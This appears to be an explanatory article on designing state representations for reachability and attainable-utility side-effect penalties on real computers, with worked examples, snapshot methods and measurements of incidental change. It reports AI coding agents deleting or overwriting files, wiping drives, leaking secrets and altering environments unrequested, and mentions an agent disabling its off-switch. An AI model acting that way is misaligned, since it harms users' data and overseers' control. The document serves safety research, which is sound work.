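# Choosing the State Representation for Reachability Penalties in Computer Environments

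## What is a reachability penalty, and where does the description of state enter?

A reachability penalty is a term in the objective of a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect reward, that lowers the reward when the agent makes states of its environment harder or impossible to reach. Researchers proposed it to reduce side effects, which are changes to the environment that the task did not require. The usual example is a robot that breaks a vase standing on its shortest path across a room. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) adds an example from computing, in which an agent that removes a virus should not delete files needlessly. No designer can list in advance everything an agent should leave alone, so a reachability penalty serves as a general substitute for that list. Once a vase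 is broken or a file is deleted, the agent can no longer reach the states in which it is intact, and a formula can count those lost states.

Computing a reachability penalty requires a list of states. In the toy worlds where researchers developed these penalties, the designer supplied a short list. A computer comes with no such list, so someone has to draw one up, and their choices affect how large the penalty is and sometimes whether there is one at all.

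### Agent, reward and baseline

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a reward function r, and a transition function p(z | x, a), which gives the probability of landing in state z after action a in state x. A state is everything about the environment, at one moment, that can affect what happens next. At time step t the agent is in state sₜ, takes action aₜ, collects the reward r(sₜ, aₜ) and moves to sₜ₊₁. A side-effect penalty changes the amount it collects to

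r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

The baseline s′ is the state we compare the actual state to. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the two, in a sense still to be defined, and β sets how heavily that distance weighs against the task.

Subtracting a penalty is less restrictive than banning irreversible acts. A strict ban would stop an agent from making an omelette, because it has to break eggs. Under a penalty, the large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase cannot outweigh the penalty for breaking it. This depends on a sensible β. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna suggested starting with a high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lowering it until the agent begins to do something useful. She called the procedure ad hoc.

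Three baselines are common. The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began. A penalty measured from this baseline also penalizes changes that would have happened anyway, so it can give the agent a reason to interfere with them. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of the moving hands of a clock. The inaction baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

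Both inaction baselines have problems. Suppose an agent is rewarded for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Under the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so the agent has some incentive to put it back after collecting the reward. The stepwise baseline removes that incentive, but it also removes some good ones. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. The stepwise baseline then treats the open door as the default, so the agent has no reason to close it before the wind knocks something over. The group had favoured the stepwise baseline in its earlier paper, but because of cases like this it now recommends running the do-nothing policy from the beginning.

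### Measuring the deviation

Reachability is a matter of how surely, and if discounted how quickly, an agent can get from one state to another when it acts as well as possible for that purpose. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᵣᴺ]

Here π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), N is the number of steps that π needs to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and γᵣ is a discount factor above 0 and at most 1. With γᵣ = 0.99, a state one step away scores 0.99 and a state a hundred steps away scores about 0.37. A state that the agent can never reach scores 0. At γᵣ = 1, the undiscounted case, the number of steps no longer matters, and R is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from x to y. Undiscounted reachability therefore measures only losses that the agent cannot fully undo, while the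 discounted version also measures delay.

The calculation runs backwards from the target. It sets R(y; y) = 1, and for every other state x it uses

R(x; y) = γᵣ · max over a of Σ p(z | x, a) · R(z; y)

with the sum running over all states z in S. In words: take the action whose possible results lie closest to the target, on average, and discount once for the step.

The simplest deviation measure built on R is the unreachability penalty, which charges the agent for making the baseline state itself hard or impossible to reach:

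d_UR(sₜ; s′ₜ) = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ)

The penalty reaches its maximum of 1 after one irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no larger penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. In a gridworld where every route to the goal made the starting state unreachable, the penalty could not steer the agent away from the damaging route.

Relative reachability repairs this by looking at all states instead of one. It is the average, over all states, of how much less reachable each is from the actual state than from the baseline:

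d_RR(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s in S, and |S| is the number of states. Taking the maximum with 0 counts only losses, so if an action makes one state easier to reach, that gain does not cancel a loss for another state.

Attainable utility replaces the states in the sum with goals. The designer supplies a set G of reward functions, and for each one V_r(s) is the best result, in discounted total reward, that the agent could obtain from state s if it pursued r alone. The penalty is the average change in these values:

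d_AU(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|G|) · Σ |V_r(s′ₜ) − V_r(sₜ)|

with the sum over the reward functions r in G. The bars make gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this with shutdown in mind: an agent that disables its off-switch can pursue more goals than one that lets itself be turned off, and a penalty on losses alone would let that pass. The two measures are close relatives. If G holds one reward function per state, paying 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent can collect each reward only once, then V_r is just the reachability of that state. What remains is the choice between counting losses and counting all change, and a designer can make that choice either way for both measures.

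### A machine with four states

A very small computer can illustrate the arithmetic. It holds a data file, which is either intact or deleted, and a cache derived from that file, which is either present or absent. The agent has three commands: "clear cache" removes the cache, "rebuild cache" restores it if the data file is intact, and "delete data" permanently deletes the file. The computer starts in state A, with the file intact and the cache present. Nothing changes unless the agent acts, so the do-nothing baseline is always A. The table uses undiscounted reachability.

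| State | Data file | Cache | States the agent can still reach | Unreachability penalty | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | intact | present | A, B, C, D | 0 | 0 |
| B | intact | absent | A, B, C, D | 0 | 0 |
| C | deleted | present | C, D | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | deleted | absent | D | 1 | 0.75 |

Clearing the cache takes the machine from A to B. From B the agent can rebuild the cache and return to A, and from A it can reach all four states, so the penalty is 0. Deleting the data takes the machine from A to C, and the agent can never return to A or B. It could reach four states and now can reach only two, so the penalty is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues work through a similar case with two vases, each whole or broken, where breaking one also gives a penalty of 0.5.

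An agent that deletes the data and then clears the cache ends in D, with a penalty of 0.75. Clearing the cache added no penalty while the data file existed, but it now adds 0.25 because the cache can't be restored. The formula needs no separate rule that caches matter more once their source is gone, since this follows from the transitions. The unreachability penalty doesn't increase when the cache is cleared, because it is already 1 in state C. The stepwise baseline would give a penalty of 0.5 for the deletion and 0.25 for the clearing, each applied once. Under the inaction baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 0.5 after its first command, then 0.75 after its second and at every later step of the episode.

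Discounting changes the penalties only slightly. With γᵣ = 0.99, the penalty for clearing the cache is (1 − γᵣ²)/4, or about 0.005, because the cache has to be rebuilt. The penalty for deleting the data is (1 + γᵣ)/4, just under 0.5.

Suppose the agent's task is to free disk space in a single step. Clearing the cache earns a reward of 1, and deleting a data file earns 1.2 because the file is bigger. Without a penalty, the agent deletes the file. The penalty reduces the value of deletion to 1.2 − 0.5β and leaves the value of clearing the cache at 1, so the agent keeps the file at any β above 0.4. If the user wanted the file gone, and the reward were 5 for deleting it and 0 for clearing the cache, the agent would delete it at any β below 10.

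### Where the set of states enters

The formula for relative reachability uses S openly in two places and relies on it again inside R.

The sum runs over S, so a situation missing from S cannot add to the penalty, however much people care about it. All the states in S also carry equal weight. The penalty for deleting the data is 0.5 because the file is intact in two of the four states, regardless of how much the file is worth to its owner. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people often value the reachability of some states far more than that of others, and they suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. Someone would still have to specify which states to weight.

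The penalty also depends on how many states are listed, because the sum is divided by that number. Suppose the designer adds a fifth state, a machine with a second disk, which no command can bring about. It is unreachable before and after every action, so the sum does not change. But the agent now loses access to two states out of five instead of two out of four, so the penalty for deleting the data falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The designer would have to raise β by a quarter to restore the old trade-off.

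The third, less obvious use is in testing whether two states are the same, because the recursion for R stops when the agent arrives at the target. In their gridworld experiments, Krakovna and colleagues began with a table in which each state was reachable only from itself, and filled in the rest as the agent moved around. Any two states the test treats as different therefore start out unreachable from each other, and stay that way until the agent's recorded moves link them. Clearing the cache gets a zero only if a machine with a rebuilt cache counts as being in state A again, even though the new cache file may have a different creation time and location on the disk. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out to Krakovna that no agent could ever return to a state if that meant putting every air molecule back in its old position.

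The other two measures also depend on the description of state. The unreachability penalty has no sum over S in its final step and no divisor, but it measures only the return to the baseline, so it depends entirely on the test of sameness. Attainable utility averages over goals, but each reward function takes a state as its input, so whoever writes the goals must use some description of state.

### From a list of states to a map

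In a gridworld these decisions are easy to miss, because the designer draws the board and the positions of the agent, the box and the vase are the state. Even there, a naive estimate of every reachability takes work proportional to the square of the number of states, as Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. The four-state machine has 16 ordered pairs. The same paper contrasts the older gridworlds, which have dozens of states, with SafeLife, a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life that has billions. A billion states make 10¹⁸ pairs. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the environment, noted that relative reachability and attainable utility both needed further research before they could be used in large, changing environments. Turner and colleagues have since used attainable utility in SafeLife. Krakovna and colleagues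 themselves call the exact measure of relative reachability intractable beyond gridworlds and propose averaging over some representative states.

For a computer, the problem starts earlier, because nobody has listed S. Papers on computer-use agents, which operate a machine through its screen or command line, include a state set in their formal problem definitions but do not list its members. In *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long repetitive office tasks, this set "captures the underlying desktop environment". In *HybridCUA* (2026), which trains agents to mix mouse actions with shell commands, the state "contains the complete computer state", while the agent sees only a screenshot and the text output of its last command. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) names some components of the state, including application memory, files, databases and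 network state, but ends its list with "other variables".

That is enough for those papers. An agent can learn from screenshots and a score without anyone knowing what S contains, and in *OS-Marathon* the score is a single reward at the end for a completed task. A reachability penalty requires more of S, because computing it involves counting states, or at least sampling them, and recognising a state when it recurs. This may be partly why the idea has not spread far. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), reinforcement-learning researchers penalise agents for making states unreachable, whereas language-model agent researchers have mostly looked at harmful effects during evaluation, for example by replacing real tools with emulated ones and watching what the agent does.

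The way forward is to give up on the full state and work with a shorter description. Reinforcement-learning theory has a standard object for this. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a state abstraction as a function

φ: S → S_φ

that maps each true state of the environment to an abstract one. The terms state representation and abstraction both refer to such a map. All the full states that φ sends to the same description form a cell, and the representation treats them as identical. A penalty computed on descriptions sums over S_φ in place of S, divides by the number of descriptions, and counts two full states x and y as the same whenever φ(x) = φ(y). One way to build φ is from a list of measurements. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, formalise an older proposal of this kind, in which billions of features, from the air pressure in Dhaka to the closing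 price of a stock exchange, together describe the world.

In the AXRP interview, Krakovna said that φ should be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences that matter to people. It should distinguish a green vase from a red one if someone prefers green, but it can ignore where the molecules are. This criterion is reasonable, but applying it requires knowing what people care about. Krakovna accepts this, as she doubts that an impact measure can be both useful and free of human values.

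The four-state machine already comes from such a map. A real computer with an intact data file and a cache also has a clock, a process table, logs and thousands of other files, and state A covers every configuration of them. A coarser map could ignore the data file and record only the cache, leaving two descriptions, "cache present" and "cache absent". Deleting the data then doesn't change the description, so the agent receives no penalty for it.

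Besides missing that penalty, the abstract model can mispredict what commands do. Predicting a command's effect on a cell means weighting the full states inside it, and *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) requires only that the weights in each cell form a probability distribution. The cell "cache absent" contains B, where rebuilding works, and D, where the data file is gone and rebuilding always fails. With equal weights, the abstract model gives "rebuild cache" an even chance of success at every attempt, so in the model an agent that keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually, even when the actual machine is in D.

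## What makes up the state of a computer in which an agent works?

In the four-state machine, the whole environment was one data file and its cache. A real computer also has running programs, settings, passwords, logs and accounts on other people's servers. These all belong to the state because they can affect what happens next. A background program can overwrite a file an hour from now, and an expired password can stop tonight's backup. The designer of a state representation will have to leave most of this out, and should know what is there before deciding what to omit.

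### Kinds of state and where they sit

Operating-system designers sorted this material long ago, mostly by purpose and by how long it has to last. On Linux, the *XDG Base Directory Specification* (Bastian, Karlitskaya and colleagues, 2021) gives each user one directory for data, one for configuration and one for caches. Another directory holds state in the specification's narrower sense: logs, histories, lists of recently used files and undo records, which should persist between restarts but are not important or portable enough to count as data. Sockets (the endpoints through which programs exchange data) and similar runtime files go in a directory that the system must remove when the user fully logs out.

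The Linux Foundation's *The /var Hierarchy* specifies where the machine as a whole keeps logs, caches, mailboxes, print queues, lock files and temporary files that survive a reboot. Some directories don't hold stored files in the ordinary sense. According to the Linux man-pages, the system's reference manual, `/proc` gives information about running processes and the kernel, while `/run` describes the system since it last booted.

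The table sorts the contents of a typical machine into eight kinds. The sign `~` stands for the user's home directory.

| Kind of state | Where it sits | What changes it | Does it outlive a restart? | Which snapshots capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File contents | Disk: project folder, home directory, `/var/lib` | Editors, shell commands, installers | Yes | File-system layers and snapshots; container images, except mounted volumes; version control, for tracked files only |
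| File metadata: owner, permissions, times, links | Disk, alongside the file | Permission commands, moves and copies; for times, ordinary reading and writing | Yes | File-system layers and snapshots; version control keeps little beyond symbolic links and whether a file is executable |
| Running processes, their memory and connections | Working memory and kernel tables | Every step a program executes | No | Process checkpoints, with exceptions; virtual-machine snapshots |
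| Configuration | `~/.config`, `/etc`, environment variables | Settings menus, installers, hand edits | Files do; variables in a running process don't | As for files; process checkpoints hold the variables |
| Credentials | Key files, `.env` files, process memory; their validity sits with the issuer | Sign-in, expiry, revocation | A stored string does; its validity doesn't depend on the restart | File snapshots hold the string; no local snapshot holds its validity |
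| Caches | `~/.cache`, `/var/cache` | Almost any program, almost any run | Usually | File-system layers and snapshots; users normally exclude them from version control |
| Logs and histories | `/var/log`, `~/.local/state` | Most programs, by adding lines | Yes | File-system layers and snapshots |
| Remote resources | Someone else's server; the machine holds an address or identifier | Requests from the agent, and from anyone else with access | Yes, a local restart doesn't touch them | No local snapshot; a database dump or the service's own version history |

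Metadata matters, even though much of it is timestamps. For example, an agent that changes the permissions on a folder can lock a backup program out of it without changing any content.

Memory changes much faster than disk, but most people would rather lose the contents of memory than the files on disk. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates of change while a coding agent searched for fixes to software bugs. An average step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file system.

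### What each snapshot leaves out

A snapshot is a stored copy of part of a computer's state at one moment, and none of the common snapshot methods copies the whole state.

Version control is the recovery tool programmers know best. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, point out that Git tracks only selected files inside one project. It skips files the user has told it to ignore, which are often sensitive or large. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. If an agent deletes a project's `.git` folder, the working files stay the same, but the agent can no longer reach any earlier version. A state representation that reads only the working files would record no change.

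A copy-on-write file system leaves old data in place and writes changes elsewhere. OverlayFS, which is built into Linux, keeps a read-only base and collects all changes in a writable layer above it. This captures files of every type, but a single layer shows only the combined changes, not which command made them. ZFS and Btrfs can take snapshots of whole folder trees. Zhong and colleagues note that these snapshots cover only paths selected in advance and mix the agent's changes with those of every other program writing there.

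Many agents work inside a container, which is an isolated group of processes with its own view of the file system. Docker, the best-known container tool, has a command that saves a container's file changes and settings as a new image. The image leaves out mounted volumes, which are folders attached from outside the container and often hold databases.

None of these methods saves a running program. Process checkpoints do, and the standard Linux tool for making them is CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace), which stores a program's memory, open files and network connections. CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed* lists many exceptions. By default, the tool can't save a program that has connections outside the group it is saving, or one that holds a file lock. Most hardware devices also prevent a checkpoint while a program is using them, because the program may have loaded state into the device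 that CRIU has no general way to read back. CRIU can't save an application on an ordinary desktop either, since part of the application's state is in the separate program that draws the screen. This is a problem for agents that work by looking at the screen and clicking.

Restoring a process from a checkpoint also requires its files to still be there. CRIU's *Advanced usage* describes a program that keeps running after the checkpoint and deletes a file it had open. Restoring the program then fails because CRIU can't open the deleted file.

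Files and processes therefore have to come from the same moment. Dong and colleagues explain that rolling back only the files leaves the running program with contents in memory that no longer exist on disk, while rolling back only the program leaves its memory referring to files that have since changed. In their comparison of existing methods, Git worktrees, plain folder copies, Docker images and Btrfs snapshots capture only files, and snapshots from Firecracker, a lightweight virtual machine, capture only processes. Two commercial-style agent sandboxes and the group's own system capture both. A database dump captures less than any of these, because it contains only the tables of one database.

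*TenonAgent* (2026) avoids the problem by restricting the agent so that there is less state to capture. The system frees memory by shutting down idle sandboxes and rebuilding them later. It can do this only if the workflow runs each action as a fresh process and no later action depends on a background program, an open socket or a shell session left over from an earlier one. Anything that has to last goes into designated folders, and the system can rebuild the rest from a base image. If the workflow starts a background server that it needs, the sandbox stays running. A designer of penalties could impose the same rules. A state description that covers the designated folders would then include everything on the machine that later actions depend on, except the base image, which never changes. However, a lot of ordinary work, such as testing a web server, breaks these rules.

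### Original and derived data

Snapshot methods treat every file alike, but losing some files does almost no harm. Derived data, such as a cache, a search index or a compiled program, can be rebuilt from other data. Photographs, essays and customers' orders are original data, which can't be rebuilt this way.

The conventional Linux folder layout reflects this distinction. The standard's section on */var/cache* requires applications to be able to regenerate or restore anything they keep there, so that an administrator can delete it to free disk space without losing data. AWS's */var (persistent variable system data)* gives examples from Amazon's version of Linux. The package manager keeps its cached list of available software under `/var/cache` and rebuilds it at the next refresh. PostgreSQL databases and the record of installed software are stored under `/var/lib`, and erasing them does lose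 data.

Folder names give an easy first guess at what a penalty can ignore, but programs don't have to follow the convention. Whether data is derived also depends on the rest of the state. A compiled program is derived only while its source code and a working compiler exist, and the package list only while a server still offers it. The same was true in the four-state machine, where clearing the cache incurred no penalty until the data file was gone.

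A folder's contents can be original even when most changes to them are routine. For example, a program adds lines to its log all day, but if an agent erases the log, no one can regenerate it because the events it recorded are over.

Rebuilding derived data also takes time, and a discounted penalty includes that delay. Dong and colleagues timed one method that copies files but saves no processes, so it has to recreate a program's memory. That memory fully qualified as derived data, but restoring it was slow. A single restore took 14.2 seconds, of which copying files accounted for 4%, restarting the agent and reloading its indexes for 45%, and repeating its earlier actions for 51%.

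### State held on the machine and state held elsewhere

The state described so far sits on a computer that someone could, in principle, copy. Agents also act on calendars, databases and cloud accounts that belong to other organisations. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates local state, meaning the files and processes inside the agent's sandbox, from remote state, which a service provider owns and which the agent can observe and change only through that provider's interface. The paper gives the example of an agent that cleans up records in a remote database and writes a local report of what it changed. Rolling back the sandbox removes the report but does not undo the changes to the database. Every sandbox checkpoint in the paper's survey of existing tools has this gap.

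Some things have part of their state inside a container and part outside it. CRIU's *External resources* uses "external" for anything the tool can't save and restore without help, usually for this reason.

An access token is the clearest case. It is a string of characters that a program sends to a server to prove it has permission. The string is stored in a local file, so any file snapshot copies it, but whether it still works depends on a record on the server. If an agent revokes the token, the local file doesn't change, and snapshots of it taken before and after are identical. Restoring the disk from an earlier snapshot therefore won't make the token work again.

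Systems that restore agents have had to plan for this. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime that controls what each agent is permitted to do, rechecks permissions when it starts a copy of an agent from a checkpoint and drops any that have expired or been revoked. *ACRFence* (2026) handles single-use credentials. After a restore, the agent has the credential again but no memory of having used it, so the system keeps its own log of calls that use these credentials and warns the agent before it tries to reuse one.

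Suppose the token string is either present or absent on the machine, and the server either accepts or rejects the token, which makes four states. The agent can delete the string, copy it back from a password manager, or revoke the token permanently. Deleting the string leaves all four states reachable, so the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is 0. Revoking the token leaves only the two states in which the server rejects it, so the penalty is 0.5. But if the representation records only local files, its only descriptions are "string present" and "string absent". Revoking the token changes neither the current description nor which descriptions are reachable, so the penalty is 0. For the penalty to reflect the revocation, the representation would need to include a fact that only the server can supply, such as its reply to a harmless test request.

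For some remote services, software can record how to undo a change, although there is no equivalent for an email that has already arrived. Guo and colleagues place a proxy between the agent and a database. The proxy saves the affected rows before each change and refuses any request it can't reverse. When such an undo exists, there is good reason to count the earlier remote state as still reachable. However, the prototype handles only database commands and assumes that nobody else is changing the same data in the meantime.

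### Where agents have done damage

A designer who can't represent everything would like to know which parts of a machine agents harm. Zhong and colleagues, who built a file system called YoloFS that holds back an agent's changes until the user approves them, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Of these reports, 205 are GitHub issues, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The group left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destruction. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

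Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm and 49 describe a demonstrated attack. The figures on harm exclude the remaining 83, which describe weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. Among the other 207, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix, for example with Git.

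In 42% of the cases the harm reached outside the project folder, to system files (15%), the user's own files (14%) or secrets (13%). One agent corrupted a settings file while installing a tool, then deleted the file and with it all the server configurations and tokens it contained. Another removed the entire set of compilers while trying to fix one missing file.

These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often an agent causes harm per hour of work. People are more likely to report a wiped drive than a lost comment, and security researchers, who supplied many of the exploits, tend to look for leaks. The collection also covers only file systems, so it leaves out damage to remote databases and cloud accounts. Including those cases would raise the share outside the project above 42%.

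Even so, the figure is a strong argument against representing only the project folder, which is the most convenient choice because it is small and often already under version control. With that representation, the penalty would miss some or all of the harm in about two cases out of five, including the worst cases in the collection, such as erased home directories and wiped drives. Treating every change outside the folder as damage would also be wrong, because package managers write to shared directories as part of normal work.

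An agent that leaks a secret key by reading it and sending it to a stranger may leave every file on the machine unchanged. But the system can no longer return to the state in which only the owner knows the key, and no inventory of the local disk includes that state. A penalty can register the leak only if the representation records who else holds the secret, or a rough proxy such as whether a process that read the key has since sent data out.

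### How often agents change things nobody asked them to

Measuring rates requires an experiment. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) built about 7,400 tasks from 115 real software projects. In each task, the agent writes a missing function, moves or deletes files, or runs or tests existing code. The paper tested three open-source agent frameworks (OpenHands, smolagents and Agno) with three models each, and Claude Code with one model.

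To find unrequested changes to files, they compared the project before and after each run, leaving out cache files created by running code and new files that the agent removed before finishing. They had a language model read the agent's logs to judge whether the agent had made unnecessary changes to the environment, such as installing packages or altering system settings. The model agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of 200 sample runs. That result is less impressive if violations were rare in the sample, because always answering "no violation" would then score well too.

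The table gives the lowest and highest share of runs with each violation across the ten combinations of framework and model.

| Violation | Writing code | Managing files | Running and testing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified unrelated files | 0–3.2% | 0–21.5% | 0–30% |
| Created unrequested files | 0–10.3% | 0–6.5% | 2.5–79% |
| Deleted files without being asked | 0–0.5% | 3.5–24% | 0–3.5% |
| Altered the environment unnecessarily | 0–10% | 1–15.5% | 0.5–53% |

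The ranges are wide partly because the framework matters as much as the model. When running and testing code, Gemini 2.5 Flash altered the environment in 53% of runs under OpenHands, 11% under smolagents and 5% under Agno. The Agno figure is less reassuring because the agent failed to do the task 97.5% of the time in that setting. The models all date from 2025 and current ones may well behave differently, so the results are more useful as a guide to the kinds of side effect that occur in routine work than as an estimate of today's rates.

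Most of these violations should incur only a small reachability penalty. The 79% figure is for Claude Code, which mostly left behind test and draft scripts. Some of those may have been legitimate, because the instructions for testing tasks allowed the agent to create a separate test setup. The agent can delete a leftover script, so the undiscounted penalty is 0, even if users find the clutter annoying. For modified and deleted files, the penalty depends on whether another copy exists. The agent can restore an old version from Git, but if the file contained an afternoon of uncommitted work, the agent can't recover that work and the penalty should be substantial.

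The agent must also be able to use the copy, because reachability is defined by what the agent can do. A backup on a drive that only the owner can open doesn't make the old state reachable for the agent, even if the owner could restore it in five minutes. A designer who wants to count such backups has to add the owner's restore command to the available actions.

By this test, a useful penalty should count the loss of original files, version history, logs, settings whose old values exist nowhere else, and permissions that the agent can't restore. It should also count revoked credentials and remote changes that can't be undone. It can ignore cleared caches, restarted programs and new temporary files, as long as whatever they depend on is intact. The benchmark's environment category includes both kinds of change. Do and colleagues give two typical examples, installing dependencies and running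 `git checkout`. An agent can usually uninstall a package, but running `git checkout` on a file with uncommitted edits overwrites them with the last committed version and keeps no copy.

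## Why does comparing raw snapshots fail?

The simplest representation of a computer's state is a raw snapshot. Two states then count as the same only if every byte matches, and a state diff, the list of differences between two snapshots, shows everything that has changed. The designer doesn't have to decide what matters. But a working computer almost never returns to exactly the same bytes, so a penalty based on raw snapshots treats nearly every earlier state as permanently unreachable. Much of the difference is incidental change, which comes from ordinary operation and matters to nobody, such as a new timestamp or the name of a temporary file.

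### Sources of incidental change

Incidental change falls into three classes. Background change happens whether or not the agent acts. Command-triggered change follows almost any command, harmless or harmful. Random change differs between two runs that start from the same state and execute the same commands.

| Source | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Clocks | System time, time since the last restart | Background |
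| Background jobs | Update checks, nightly backups, clean-up of old logs | Background |
| Access times | The time at which a program last read a file | Mostly command-triggered |
| Log lines | Command history, an agent's transcript | Command-triggered; background programs add lines too |
| Caches | Compiled copies of scripts, package lists | Mostly command-triggered |
| Process numbers | The number the system gives each new process | Command-triggered; the exact number can vary between runs |
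| Random names | Temporary files, session identifiers | Random |

A baseline can cancel only some of these classes of change. If the penalty compares the actual machine with one on which the agent did nothing, background change appears on both machines and can cancel. Command-triggered change appears only on the machine where the agent acted, so it does not cancel. Random change can differ between the two machines, so it may not cancel even when it appears on both.

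### How much changes

Memory changes constantly, even on a machine nobody is using. In *A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps*, Oliveri and Balzarotti (2025) ran three operating systems on virtual machines with 4 GiB of memory. They left each machine alone for 30 minutes, then recorded every write by the kernel, the core of the operating system, for ten minutes. Ubuntu's kernel wrote to 129,432 different pages (4 KiB blocks) per minute, or about 12% of memory. Windows 10 wrote to 88,784 pages per minute, while vxWorks, a system for industrial devices, wrote to only 145. Dong and colleagues found a share similar to Ubuntu's for a coding agent's process memory at each step.

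Copying memory while the machine runs adds another problem, because the copy mixes pages from different moments and may describe a state the machine was never in. When Oliveri and Balzarotti simulated such a copy, they found that up to 15% of the kernel's pointers (stored addresses of other data) on Linux, and up to 27% on Windows, led to data that had changed by the time the tool copied it. Pausing a virtual machine during the copy avoids this mixing.

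Disks change much less. Livelsberger (2010), in *A Baseline for XP Boot Changes*, started a fresh Windows XP machine with no network connection, left it idle for two minutes, shut it down and compared the disk with its earlier copy. Over five rounds, an average of 13,865 sectors (about 7 MB) changed, in 40 to 45 files. Most of the changed file content was in the page file, which Windows uses as an extension of memory, and the rest included logs, settings and temporary files. Startup and shutdown caused some of these changes, so the figures overstate how much the disk changes while the machine is idle. Wolahan, Lorenzo and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Leveraging of Data Deduplication*, found that half an hour of ordinary internet browsing on Windows 10 modified 550 files, 0.5% of the total.

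A backup program can manage a half-percent change between snapshots, but a test of whether two states are the same will treat them as different if even one byte has changed.

Running a command changes the system in incidental ways. According to *Signature Based Detection of User Events for Post-Mortem Forensic Analysis* (2013), each launch of Internet Explorer 8 updated the access and modification times of the same three files, and only the modification times of four more. On Linux, the shell starts a short-lived process for each command, and some tools create temporary files and delete them moments later. In *Crab*, a system for saving and restoring agents' sandboxes, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) observe that if every such event counted, nearly every turn an agent takes would appear to change the state. Yet more than 75% of turns left nothing that a recovery would need. That figure doesn't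 directly measure how many turns lack side effects, because a turn that only reads a file can still expose a password.

Agents also record their own actions. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's machine. They copied the disk after each action, compared each copy with the previous one, and had to filter out background noise to isolate the action's effects. OpenClaw writes every tool call, with its arguments and result, to a transcript. When someone deletes a session, the software only renames the transcript and adds a timestamp. Almost anything the agent does therefore leaves a lasting record.

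Random change is easiest to see when someone repeats the same work. For example, compiling the same program twice can produce different files. Among the causes, *Reproducible Builds* (2021) distinguishes uncontrolled inputs, such as the system time or the folder's location, from true randomness, such as random numbers and the order in which processes run. *Nix* (2026), on the Nix package manager, adds the order in which parallel tasks finish and some programming languages store data.

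Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, measured how often such differences occur by building each of 1,123 Dockerfiles (recipes for container images) twice. Only 30 pairs of images, or 2.7%, were identical. Standardising the timestamps made another 209 match, but 884 still differed, so a designer who ignored only timestamps would still see differences in most of these images. Among the remaining differences that Solarin examined, 43% of cases involved system logs, 37% caches or databases, and 9% random data. Some Dockerfiles download the latest version of a package, so a new release between the two builds could explain part of the mismatch.

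### A log that any command sets

The four-state machine illustrates how incidental changes affect a penalty. So far, clearing its cache has had a relative reachability penalty of 0, and deleting its data file has had a penalty of 0.5.

Adding a one-bit log gives the machine eight states. The log starts empty, any command fills it, and nothing can empty it. The do-nothing baseline is the starting state, with the file intact, the cache present and the log empty. From there the agent can reach five states: the starting state and all four combinations of file and cache with the log filled. It can't reach the other three, because no command clears the cache or deletes the file without filling the log.

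After clearing the cache, the agent can still reach four of those five states. It has lost only the starting state, so the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is 1/8. After deleting the data, it can reach only two, so it has lost three and the penalty is 3/8. The unreachability penalty is 1 in both cases, so it no longer distinguishes clearing the cache from deleting the data.

Relative reachability still does, but a more informative log weakens it. Suppose the log records which command came first. It then has four possible readings (empty, "clear", "rebuild" or "delete"), and the machine has 16 states. From the start the agent can reach 11:

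- the starting state;
- four states in which the log reads "clear";
- four in which it reads "rebuild", since running that command while the cache is present changes only the log;
- two in which it reads "delete", because by then the file is gone.

If the agent clears the cache first, only the four "clear" states remain reachable, so it has lost seven states and the penalty is 7/16. If it deletes the data first, only the two "delete" states remain reachable, so it has lost nine and the penalty is 9/16.

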